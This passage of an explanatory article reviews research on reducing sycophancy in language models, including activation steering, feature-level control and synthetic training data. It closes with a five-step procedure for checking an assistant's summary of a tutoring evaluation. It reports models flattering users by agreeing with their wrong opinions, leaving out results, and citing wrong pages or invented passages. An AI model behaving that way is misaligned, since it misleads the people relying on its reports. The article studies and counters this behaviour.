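The fall from 100 to 70 per cent is based on at most 60 replies from one model, so its exact size is uncertain. Steering had much less effect on a second model, Mistral-7B, lowering agreement on the sycophantic topics from 96 to 85 per cent. That drop was too small for a useful test of whether steering left agreement with true statements intact.

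More precise methods might avoid the problem. Llama-3-8B's internal states differed between sycophantic agreement and agreement with facts, but Buchan derived the adjustment from every kind of agreement, so it affected both. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* used a separate direction for each and could mostly change one without changing the other.

Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, had a model rewrite replies in seven grades, from strongly anti-sycophantic to strongly sycophantic. They then adjusted only the internal features that rose steadily with the grade. This reduced sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B more than the other methods they compared. But their measure counts validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing, so a low score does not show that the model still agrees with users who are right.

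Training can also teach a model to ignore users' opinions. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that additional training on artificial examples stopped Google's PaLM models from following users' wrong opinions about sums. The training worked best when the researchers removed examples containing claims the model could not identify as true or false, since without that ability a model has no good basis for telling which opinions to reject.

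A fair test for the tutoring case would use two evaluations, one showing that the scheme failed and one showing that it worked. The official would say both times that it had failed. A good remedy would make the assistant disagree with the official when the evaluation showed success and still agree when it showed failure. An assistant that disagreed both times would be making the same kind of mistake Gemini made when it told a broadcaster that the stranded astronauts were a misconception.

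### A procedure for the tutoring evaluation

The official can't adjust the assistant's attention or internal state, but can control what it receives and check what it writes. No published study has tested the following procedure as a whole.

1. Ask for the findings before stating a view. The official should use a new conversation with the memory feature off and ask an open question. This step has the best evidence behind it. Stated opinions changed answers in many experiments, and stored opinions did so even more, although most of those experiments used short prompts.

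2. Repeat the request with the chapters in a different order. Ma found that the article placed first had a small influence on the wording of an overview, and many question-answering tests found that position affected accuracy. Comparing two orders is therefore a reasonable check, but nobody has shown that it makes summaries of long reports more complete. The official should keep each chapter whole and label it with its original page numbers.

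3. Ask again with opposite views. In separate conversations, the official would say that the scheme failed and that it worked, then make the same request. Researchers use this reversal to measure sycophancy, so there is good evidence for it as a test when they repeat it many times. One pair of replies is much weaker evidence. If the assistant mentions the page-70 result in 70 per cent of replies regardless of the opinion, two replies will differ on it 42 per cent of the time by chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Even so, the extra replies are useful for finding omissions. If they were independent, all four from steps 1 to 3 would leave the result out less than 1 per cent of the time (0.3⁴). A shared cause, such as the result's position, would make that more likely.

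4. Request the strongest passage against the conclusion, with a quotation and page number. The evidence for this step is indirect and mixed. Similar instructions helped some models but not others in Xiao and Yu's searches and in Jhaveri and colleagues' number puzzles. Reasoning alone is not a dependable substitute, as the mixed results from Sadhu and colleagues' puzzles suggest. The official should also allow the answer "there is none", because a model may otherwise present a weak passage as a strong one.

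5. Read the page. The official should check that the quotation is there and read the text around it, including any table it refers to. This needs no experiment to justify it, because the evaluation itself is the authority on what it contains, and the models in the Australian trial gave unreliable page numbers. If the quotation is missing, searching the document for a few of its words will show whether the assistant gave the wrong page or made up the passage. Checking a cited page cannot reveal a result that no reply mentioned, so the official should also look through the table of contents for chapters that none of the replies covered.
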